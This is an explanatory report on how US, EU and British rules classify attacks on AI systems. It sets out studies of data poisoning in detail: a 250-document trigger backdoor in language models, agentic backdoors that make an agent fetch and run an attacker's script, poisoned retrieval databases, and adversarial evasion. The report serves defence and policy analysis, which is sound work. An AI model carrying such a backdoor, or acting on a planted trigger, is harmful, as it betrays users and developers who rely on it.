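NIST's publication page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has a notice, dated 3 June 2025, of an error on page x, which NIST may correct in a future revision. Page x is the first page of the index and lists all the codes for predictive systems, so anyone building a compliance tool on those codes should check the notice first.

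### "Privacy" in place of "confidentiality"

NIST keeps two of the three classic security properties, integrity and availability, but replaces the third, confidentiality, with privacy. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues say they are following researchers in adversarial machine learning, who use "privacy" for two things. One is exposing a model's training data, which may include people's medical records. The other is learning the model's parameters or design, which are company secrets rather than personal information.

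A developer can't assume one defence will protect both the training data and the model. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record from a model's output. According to the report, it protects against membership inference but gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

The report also distinguishes data confidentiality during training from privacy afterwards. Several hospitals could use cryptography to train a model together without sharing their records, but someone might still learn something about a patient by asking the finished model the right questions. A traditional security audit could miss this leak because no one had broken into any hospital's files.

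The label matters more in a statute than in a research survey. A court unfamiliar with the field could easily read "privacy-based attacks" in S. 4230 as meaning only attacks on personal information. S. 5061 reduces that risk by naming model extraction separately.

### What NIST leaves out

Both editions exclude ordinary cyberattacks on the computers and platforms that run AI systems, which NIST leaves to existing security taxonomies. The taxonomy therefore covers an attacker who reconstructs some of a model's parameters through queries but not one who steals them from a server, although the developer may lose the same secret in both cases.

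NIST did not apply this rule consistently in 2024. That year's edition has a section on model files that can run hidden code when someone opens them, a conventional software flaw with entries in the CVE list. The 2025 edition drops the section and limits its discussion of supply chains to attacks that depend on the statistical nature of machine learning. It still mentions extracting a model by measuring a device's electromagnetic emissions, which is an attack on the hardware.

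The other exclusion concerns unintentional flaws. In the 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues excluded design faults, implementation faults and biased data, even where an adversary might exploit them. Accidental but exploitable faults, such as Heartbleed, are close to what "vulnerability" ordinarily means. The narrower 2025 wording excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

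The wording differs because NIST catalogued attacks and discusses the underlying weaknesses only in passing. The clearest example is its remark that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary text. No NISTAML code refers to this weakness, even though it underlies much of both direct and indirect prompt injection, and therefore attacks under all four goals.

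### The codes in later NIST work

In March 2025 NIST said it planned to update the report every year. The report's publication page lists no later edition, and NIST's own security projects were still citing the 2025 edition in October 2026. Those projects have begun to use the codes.

The main example is a set of "control overlays" for AI, which select and adapt controls from NIST's large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for particular kinds of system. A draft outline by NIST (2026), prepared for a workshop that January, covers predictive AI. NIST develops the overlay by matching attacks and defences in the 2025 taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, and the proposed format has a space for the relevant NISTAML code beside each control. The outline divides a system's life into training, deployment and maintenance, one more stage than the taxonomy has. Further volumes would cover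 generative AI, developers and AI agents, and the whole series is due in 2027 if resources allow.

The project now has a different name. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project still draws on the 2025 taxonomy, but its stated purpose is to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's security staff use the traditional term "confidentiality" for the project as a whole, but the taxonomy they use for attacks has "privacy" instead.

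### What a list of four loses

The extra dimensions in the overlays help an engineer choose a defence because they show what access an attacker must have, which the name of an attack often doesn't reveal. For example, some public training datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can poison one by buying an expired domain on the list and replacing its contents. The report suggests that publishers issue a digital fingerprint of each file so that developers can detect a change. A fingerprint doesn't protect against someone who offers a finished model with a backdoor already in it, because there may be no altered file to detect. Both are poisoning attacks that break integrity, and they differ in the taxonomy only by the capability the attacker needs.

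Incidents are harder to count under a scheme like this, because an attack can belong under three goals and would be counted three times if the categories were added up. NIST's short list doesn't give an incident database one label per case either, since a backdoor that leaks training data is both poisoning and a privacy attack. A database would be more useful if it recorded the stage, goal and capability in separate fields and allowed several goals per incident.

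Warner and Tillis had less need to be precise, since their four categories were only examples. But they used the names without NIST's explanations, which would have mattered to an agency applying the bill. NIST limited abuse to generative AI, whereas the bill applied it to any AI system. Energy-latency attacks don't fit NIST's definitions of evasion, poisoning or privacy attacks, so the agency would have had to rely on the bill's general wording to cover them. The senators also didn't indicate which of the two meanings of "abuse" they intended. If Congress had passed the bill in 2024, the statute would have included the abuse category, which NIST dropped within a year.

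In its March 2025 announcement, NIST listed the attacks on generative AI as evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse, changing only the fourth term of its earlier list, "abuse". The report itself gives a different list for generative systems: poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. A legislator who copied the announcement's four terms would have no obvious category for an outsider who plants instructions in a web page, although NIST's first announcement had used "abuse" for a similar attack.

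## AI-specific vulnerabilities in European and British rules

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, already covers attacks on AI. It sets detailed technical requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It uses the word "vulnerabilities" without defining it and lists attacks, whereas the US bills would define an AI security vulnerability and then give examples of attacks.

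### The list in Article 15(5)

Under the fifth paragraph, high-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions for "AI specific vulnerabilities" must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things.

| Item | Explanation in the Act | What the item names |
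|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data set | An attack |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating pre-trained components used in training | An attack |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | An input, or the attack that uses it |
| Confidentiality attacks | None | An attack |
| Model flaws | None | A property of the system |

The last item, model flaws, differs from the others because it is a weakness in the system rather than an attack on it. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page describes the list as cyber-attacks and omits model flaws. The law firm Lewis Silkin includes them but calls the whole list "a series of vulnerabilities", which classes data poisoning as a weakness in the system too.

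"Model flaws" probably means defects that an attacker can exploit, rather than any defect in a model, because the paragraph before it already deals with errors and faults. On that reading, it is the most useful item in the list because it points to what a provider has to repair. A language model's inability to separate instructions from data would count as such a flaw, although NIST's index has no code for it.

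The list has no category for abuse. The general duty partly makes up for this, since someone who repurposes a system does "alter" its use. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page also alters the system's outputs, and the planted text is arguably an input designed to make the model err. Jailbreaks are harder to place because "unauthorised" here describes the person, and a customer who talks a chatbot out of its restrictions is normally an authorised user. In the Senate bills, by contrast, "without authorization" describes the act of subverting the system.

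The Act's list includes confidentiality attacks, but copying a model or extracting its training data need not change the model's use, outputs or performance. Recital 76, part of the Act's preamble, covers these attacks by adding attempts to compromise a system's security properties. It groups its examples by the asset attacked, with data poisoning under training data, and adversarial attacks and membership inference under trained models. It also makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for taking suitable measures. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

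Article 15 separates robustness from security, covering accidental errors in paragraph 4 and hostile interference in paragraph 5, much as the Senate bills separate safety incidents from security incidents. Machine learning researchers would not necessarily make this distinction. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) points out that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly with or without an adversary. An engineer may well use the same training method against both errors and attacks. Paragraph 4 also covers systems that keep learning after sale and requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An attacker can use the same loops to poison the system.

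These duties do not bind providers yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

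### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, does define a vulnerability. The Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI, and a vulnerability is "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of such a product that a cyber threat can exploit. An *exploitable* vulnerability is one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operational conditions. An *actively exploited* vulnerability is one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission.

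Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. This duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). According to the Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), it also covers products already on the market, whereas most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027 and apply to older products only after a substantial modification.

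### Whether a model that attackers can fool has a "vulnerability"

The first obstacle to applying the Act is that a model may not count as a product. The Act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and a model's parameters are numbers. This matters mainly when a file of parameters is published alone. In a finished application, the code that runs the model is part of the same product, and the Act's definition of a vulnerability covers flaws in the product as a whole.

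Whether the Act applies also depends on where the model runs. Under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, the Act covers software that a user obtains and runs but not software that the user only accesses remotely. A chatbot in a web browser is therefore generally outside the Act. But if a phone app depends on a model that the app's manufacturer runs in the cloud, the model can count as part of the product.

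Once a product is in scope, evasion fits the definition of a vulnerability well. A classifier that misreads slightly altered images has a "susceptibility" even if nobody can find a faulty line of code, and EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include someone who alters the images. But Annex I of the Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to the manufacturer's risk assessment. If a general susceptibility to altered inputs counted as exploitable, manufacturers could hardly sell an image classifier. The phrase "practical operational conditions" allows a narrower reading. An attack that needs the model's parameters and pixel-perfect control of its input may reveal a vulnerability without showing that it is exploitable in the field, while a printed sticker that reliably fools a camera probably shows both.

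Whether poisoning counts as a vulnerability in the product depends on timing. Before an attack, the weakness is often that the manufacturer trains on unchecked data, which is a fault in its procedures more than in the product. After a successful backdoor attack, the product contains hidden behaviour that anyone who knows the trigger can use, which is a flaw in the ordinary sense of the word. A product that learns from its users is susceptible from the start, because an attacker can poison it after sale.

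The EU's legislators seem to have intended the broad reading. Recital 77 of the AI Act, in discussing risk assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act, gives data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples of "AI specific vulnerabilities". The recital again confuses attacks with vulnerabilities, but it leaves little doubt that manufacturers are supposed to consider both. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets a high-risk AI system satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act by meeting the general cybersecurity requirements, provided that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. This provision would make little sense if the general requirements did not cover poisoning and evasion.

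Reporting will be less straightforward. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer becomes aware of exploitation when an initial assessment establishes it with a reasonable degree of certainty. A server that leaks its memory has plainly malfunctioned, but a classifier makes some mistakes every day, and a manufacturer may need a long investigation to find that an attacker caused one of them. The 14-day deadline for the final report also depends on there being a fix or mitigation, and evasion may have only a partial one.

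The Commission is preparing guidance on how the two laws fit together, including their rules on incident reporting. It was working to adopt the guidance by the end of 2026, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026).

### The British mapping of 2024

Britain has no equivalent of Article 15, but its government has tried to list the weaknesses of AI systems. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence*, an assessment by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University. They reviewed academic papers, government publications and industry reports, interviewed experts and companies, and sorted their findings by phase of an AI system's life (design, development, deployment and maintenance). Each entry describes a vulnerability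 and, separately, how it can be exploited.

The assessment also labels each vulnerability by origin. The label is "AI" if the vulnerability arises only because of AI, "Software" if it comes from the underlying software and would exist anyway, and both if it can arise from either. Of the 32 entries, 11 are AI only, 6 are software only and 15 are both. The largest group therefore consists of problems like weak access controls and late security patches, which an ordinary security team would recognise.

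NIST assigns evasion to deployment, when the attacker acts, while the British assessment puts "susceptibility to input perturbation" under development, when engineers build the model that an attacker will later fool. The British placement is probably more useful to a developer planning its work, and NIST's to someone monitoring a live system. The British assessment has no separate entry for data poisoning, but includes it in the exploitation column as something attackers can do when a designer has neglected the security architecture, threat modelling or privacy safeguards.

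The labels are less reliable than the rule behind them. "Insider threats" is marked as AI only, though insider threats existed long before machine learning. Extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions is marked as both, though it requires a language model. "Model stealing" is listed as a vulnerability, but it is an attack. The distinction is useful for "inadequate input validation", which is listed once as a software flaw that permits SQL injection and again as an AI flaw that permits prompt injection. Programmers have a dependable remedy only for the software flaw.

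### The British code and the standards

The department followed this work with a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code has thirteen principles, arranged by stages in a system's life, and does not divide attacks into a fixed set of categories. Its introduction lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The principle on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of AI-specific attacks, and another calls for systems that withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. The code therefore covers three of NIST's four original headings, poisoning, evasion and privacy, in some form. It does not use the fourth, abuse, but it does name indirect prompt injection, the main technique under that heading.

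ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same thirteen principles. The standard remains voluntary, and following it does not by itself create a legal presumption that a system complies with Article 15. A separate cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is meant to create that presumption, but the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are still writing it. The Commission singled out data poisoning and adversarial examples in its original request for prEN 18282, and the finished standard will have to address the longer list in the Act.

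British law may become more demanding. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents occur, as Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation would follow.

### A poisoned model at a hospital supplier

In July 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it gave false information, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, where anyone could download it and build on it. The British assessment includes this demonstration, called PoisonGPT, among its 23 case studies.

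Suppose a firm that supplies hospitals builds two products on a model in which a criminal has planted a backdoor. One suggests diagnoses and is a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The other is a program that hospitals install to draft appointment letters, and it is neither high-risk nor a medical device.

| Text | Diagnostic product | Letter-drafting program | Status |
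|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Supplier must take measures against poisoned models | No duty | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Exempt | Supplier must report active exploitation and severe incidents | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Exempt | Supplier must check components and deal with vulnerabilities | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
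| British code and ETSI standard | Supplier should justify its choice of model and test it | Same | Voluntary |

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices because they have their own legislation, which includes a duty to report serious incidents. The same backdoor therefore falls under different laws in a medical device and in a product that the Act covers.

The Act's term "model poisoning" fits the diagnostic product exactly if the supplier trained the downloaded model further. If the supplier used the model unchanged, it was arguably not a component "used in training", but the backdoor would still be a model flaw, and the general duty to resist outside interference would apply. The hospital, which has a smaller role, must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and tell the supplier about risks it notices.

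The supplier of the letter-drafting program will have to exercise due diligence over the model as a third-party component. If the supplier finds the backdoor, it must fix the problem and notify whoever maintains the model. The maintainer may have planted the backdoor, so the duty to notify makes less sense here than it does for an honest mistake in an open-source library.

The supplier's reporting duty depends on what the criminal has done. If the criminal used the trigger against a hospital, that would be active exploitation, and the 24-hour limit would start when the supplier learned of it. If the supplier finds the backdoor before anyone uses it, the criminal has tampered with a public file but arguably has not yet exploited anything in a hospital's system. The supplier might still have to report the backdoor as a severe incident, a term that includes incidents merely capable of harming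 the integrity of important functions. In either case, the supplier must also inform affected users.

The British assessment, which imposes no duties, would classify the case as "insecure AI supply chain", a development-stage weakness of both AI and software. Under the code and the ETSI standard, a supplier that chooses a poorly documented model should record its reasons, assess the risk and add safeguards. It should also repeat the evaluations of any released model it plans to use, although a backdoored model can pass them all if no test contains the trigger.

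## Data poisoning: a backdoor planted with 250 documents

The criminal in the hospital example tampered with a finished model. An attacker can also plant a backdoor from outside, by publishing text that a developer later collects as training data. Language models learn mainly from public text, including personal websites and blogs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that anyone can therefore write something that might end up in a training set. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

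### The experiment

The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models need more data, so the researchers used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

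To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the writing was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

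The larger models had also read more clean text, which diluted the poisoned documents more, but a greater ability to learn from few examples might have offset this. To test this, the researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. They trained 72 models, with three runs of every combination of settings.

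The researchers then tested a different behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success still depended mainly on how many the model had trained on.

### Why a fixed number matters more than a fixed share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share of its training data was therefore

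$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. Earlier experiments had given the attacker a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length that would require.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
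|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Each new generation of models is easier to poison than the last, because developers of larger models collect more pages, which gives an attacker more places to publish, and the attacker still needs only 250 documents. Poisoning would get harder with each generation if success depended on the share of the training data that was poisoned.

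This seems to conflict with the theorem by Kearns and Li, under which an attacker may need about 9 per cent of the training examples. But the attacker in the theorem wants to raise the learner's overall error rate, whereas a backdoor leaves performance on ordinary inputs alone. Damage to general quality does appear to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and measured the relative rise Δ in the model's perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed a power law,

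$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

in which C and a vary with the size of the model and the length of training. Adding clean text lowers ε and so protects the model's general quality, but it does little against a backdoor. One likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no examples that contradict the attacker's.

### More dangerous behaviour

Gibberish is a fairly mild result, although Anthropic notes that someone could put the trigger on a website to make models unusable when they read it. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it on a newly trained model, which can only continue text. Developers then train such a model further, in a stage called post-training, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. When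 the researchers trained the German-switching model on more clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. They also left open whether much larger models or more complicated behaviour would require more documents.

In a separate experiment, the researchers poisoned post-training by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Here too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

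A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They built agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, from models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time and so did not have to decide in advance what the backdoor would be for.

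The researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text, and the backdoor survived clean post-training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent issued the malicious command in about half of all single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. With the other trigger, a rare string of characters, it did so at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5 per cent of requests. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of requests without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned ones on tests of general ability.

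With only 250 documents, however, the attack failed in all five runs. The comparison with the gibberish study is slightly unfair, because these documents averaged about 200 tokens, about an eighth as much text. But even 2,500 of them, roughly as much text as the original 250, produced the command on at most 1.4 per cent of requests. So the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. A dangerous behaviour might also need a fixed but larger number of documents, but nobody has shown this yet. Hu and colleagues tried 50,000 documents with the rare trigger once at each model size. The success rates, from the smallest model to the largest, were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent, too erratic to show a pattern.

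### The kinds of poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several kinds of poisoning. Availability poisoning makes a model worse for everyone, as in the attack on SpamBayes, and developers can usually detect it with ordinary accuracy tests. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for a few chosen inputs, such as one company's loan applications. Unlike targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning relies on a trigger, a feature that changes the model's answer when it appears in an input. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier misclassified any image with the patch. Others later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

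In clean-label poisoning, the attacker contributes examples but somebody else labels them. This is usual with malware, where anyone can submit a suspicious file but antivirus software labels it. Model poisoning, or tampering with the model itself, is most common in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. PoisonGPT, the altered model on Hugging Face, is also an example of model poisoning.

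The five kinds of poisoning overlap because their names describe different things. "Availability", "targeted" and "backdoor" describe the effect on the model, "clean-label" describes a limit on the attacker's control, and "model" describes what the attacker alters. For example, a participant in federated learning who plants a backdoor is carrying out both model poisoning and backdoor poisoning. The term "clean-label" also means little when a language model learns to predict text. The correct answer for each passage is whatever comes next, so the author of a document supplies both the example and its label.

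The 250-document attack is hard to classify. It uses a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues call it a denial-of-service attack, the standard term for an attack on availability. NIST's index has no entry under availability for backdoors in generative systems, so someone recording the attack there would have to use the general data poisoning entry, which doesn't indicate that there is a trigger to look for.

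### Who supplies the trigger

In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data and later, perhaps after a year, puts the trigger into an input. The second step looks like evasion, because an altered input causes the model to make a mistake. If the trigger is on a web page that an assistant reads, it also looks like indirect prompt injection. An investigator who saw only this step could easily misclassify the attack and choose the wrong fix. For example, blocking the web page would leave the learned behaviour in the model.

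NIST's statement that a backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the later input is also out of date. The more effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur in an ordinary request on Anthropic's computers. (All the paths in the study were invented.) Using a company's name this way also lets the attacker target that company. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) responds to the length of the input, regardless of its words. Victims can unknowingly activate triggers like these themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to control the later input.

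The stage of attack is therefore a poor way to classify a backdoor, because the attacker acts during training but the harm occurs during deployment, when the attacker may do nothing.

### False documents in a database

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. Anyone who can add documents to the database can change the answers without retraining the model. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, one such attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five malicious documents per question.

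The attack is called PoisonedRAG, and researchers commonly describe such attacks as poisoning. But NIST's glossary limits data poisoning to training data, and the 2025 taxonomy puts "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection. That grouping makes sense because in both cases the attacker controls something the model reads while it works. It fits less well when the false document contains no instructions, which prompt injection normally involves. The document may contain only a wrong date or dose, and a model that relies on it is working as its developer intended.

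Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, treat the two as separate attacks. In their system, a language model judges network traffic by comparing it with labelled records of past traffic. A poisoner adds records of real attacks with the label "benign", while an injector adds an instruction to a genuine record. (They also cite NIST as including data used at run time in its definition of data poisoning, which the glossary does not do.)

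Their results support the separation, because different defences worked against injected instructions and poisoned records. Retrieving several records instead of one cut the success of injected instructions from 35–55 per cent to 0.6–2.4 per cent. The most useful defence against poisoned records was to check whether a record labelled benign looked more like the known attacks. But with 30 per cent of the records poisoned, the defended system recovered to only 57 per cent of its normal performance.

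Deleting a false document from a database ends its effect at once, but deleting a poisoned training document changes nothing until the developer retrains the model. In some ways, planting false documents in a database best fits the category that NIST's 2024 announcement called abuse, which involved incorrect information in a compromised source. NIST has since dropped that category.

### Poisoning through ordinary channels

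None of the real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe required breaking into a system. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mis-train its filter. In a third case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make the service misclassify that family.

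These systems were vulnerable because they kept learning after release from the inputs they were meant to receive, such as messages to a chatbot or suspicious files sent to VirusTotal. A single message was therefore both ordinary use and training data. It is also unclear whether the people who poisoned Tay count as third parties, since they were its users and some may only have wanted to see what it would say.

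Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, lets artists defend their work by making changes to their pictures that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on them. A model that learns from enough altered pictures of dogs may draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. The researchers designed the tool to make it more expensive for companies to train on artists' work without permission. This is technically data poisoning, since the artist changes training data to affect the model's behaviour. But artists alter only their own pictures, and a model is unaffected unless its developer copies them.

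In the Senate bills, "without authorization" refers to subverting a system, not to gaining access. Both Nightshade and the 250 documents could therefore count as unauthorized, because no developer agreed to the effect. That treats the artist and the criminal alike and would be a bad basis for punishing anyone.

The bills' test for a vulnerability is whether a third party *could* exploit the weakness, so motive matters less than it might seem. If a stranger's documents can plant hidden behaviour in a model, the weakness exists whatever the stranger intended, and the developer can address it without deciding whether the artists are right. Motive is harder to ignore when someone has to report an incident. A satirist whose invented facts end up in a model has also changed its output, but it is hard to call that an attack.

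### Where the weakness lies

The data pipeline is the most obvious place to look, since it accepts text and pictures from strangers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images, at about $60. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a dataset for training language models. Filtering helps, but it has to be extremely thorough. A filter that removes 99 per cent of poisoned documents would stop an attacker who publishes 250, but an attacker who publishes 25,000 would still get 250 through. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary technical prose worked far better than imitation chat logs, which would have been easier to filter.

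Anthropic is less pessimistic. It argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular page into the training set, not the number of documents needed, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Anthropic also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to an attack before the developer inspects the data and the model. That advantage depends on the developer having some idea what to look for.

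The training method could also be at fault for letting a model learn a rule from a few hundred examples among billions of words, though the model needs this ability to learn about a rare disease or a small village that few pages mention. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Differential privacy can limit the influence of individual examples, but it may make the model less accurate.

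A finished model with a backdoor comes closest to having an ordinary vulnerability, because anyone who knows the trigger can exploit it. Unlike Heartbleed, the backdoor can't be traced to particular lines of code, and even a tester who knows the trigger can miss it by testing too early in training. In Hu and colleagues' study, the largest agent responded to the rare trigger on 0.4 per cent of requests after its initial training and on 13.1 per cent after the first stage of post-training. It apparently had to learn the format of a conversation before it could act on what it had learned from the poisoned data.

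Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to guard against what the agent does, because no developer can guarantee clean data. They recommend restricting an agent's permissions, running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. These measures leave the backdoor in place but limit the damage it can do. A company that uses someone else's model and cannot inspect its training data can also use them.

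## Evasion: a vulnerability notice covering a whole class of models

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must first gain access to the model or its training data, but evasion needs only an altered input. CERT/CC published a notice about evasion, VU#425163, on 19 March 2020. Most of the centre's notices concern particular products, but this one covered every neural network classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method. In gradient descent, a computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose or fell slightly, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

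### The claim and the remedy

Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright wrote the notice. They said an attacker who can influence the items a model classifies can force it to make any mistake the attacker wants. In their formal version, the model gives an input x the label y, and the attacker can find an input x′ that differs from x by less than an arbitrary amount ε but gets a quite different label y′. The attacks they knew of took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

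The claim can't be literally true for every ε. A network's scores change gradually as its input changes, so any input not exactly on the border between two labels has some margin, however thin, within which the label stays the same. The claim makes sense for changes large enough to affect the model but too small to matter to a person, but the notice gives no figure for that range.

CERT/CC gave three examples of the harm. Attackers could make speech recognition transcribe words of their choosing, and specially made glasses could make face recognition mistake the wearer for someone else. In March 2019, researchers made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course by putting stickers on the road.

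CERT/CC named no affected companies in the notice. It contacted none, because the problem was generic, and pointed out that vendors seldom disclose which learning algorithms they use. It also left the severity ratings blank, so the page shows a score of 0.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended testing the model against known attacks and using adversarial training, which means including altered examples with their correct labels in the training data. It also recommended surrounding the model with other protections, as with any software. It warned that cleaning up the input before it reaches the model, or hiding the gradient, fails against an attacker who knows about the defense.

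Three of the notice's four authors discussed the reasoning behind it later that year in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). They considered whether the notice deserved a CVE identifier. Since every classifier makes some mistakes, they had to say what security policy a misclassification violates. They answered that the policy could be an acceptable error rate. An attacker who can supply inputs that would otherwise be rare raises the error rate above that limit.

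They concluded that the CVE rules of the time favoured assigning an identifier. The CVE Program had already given one to a broken cryptographic algorithm, MD5. But several people at CERT/CC preferred to treat the problem as a general type of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent, and some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require their staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, and this problem had no fix.

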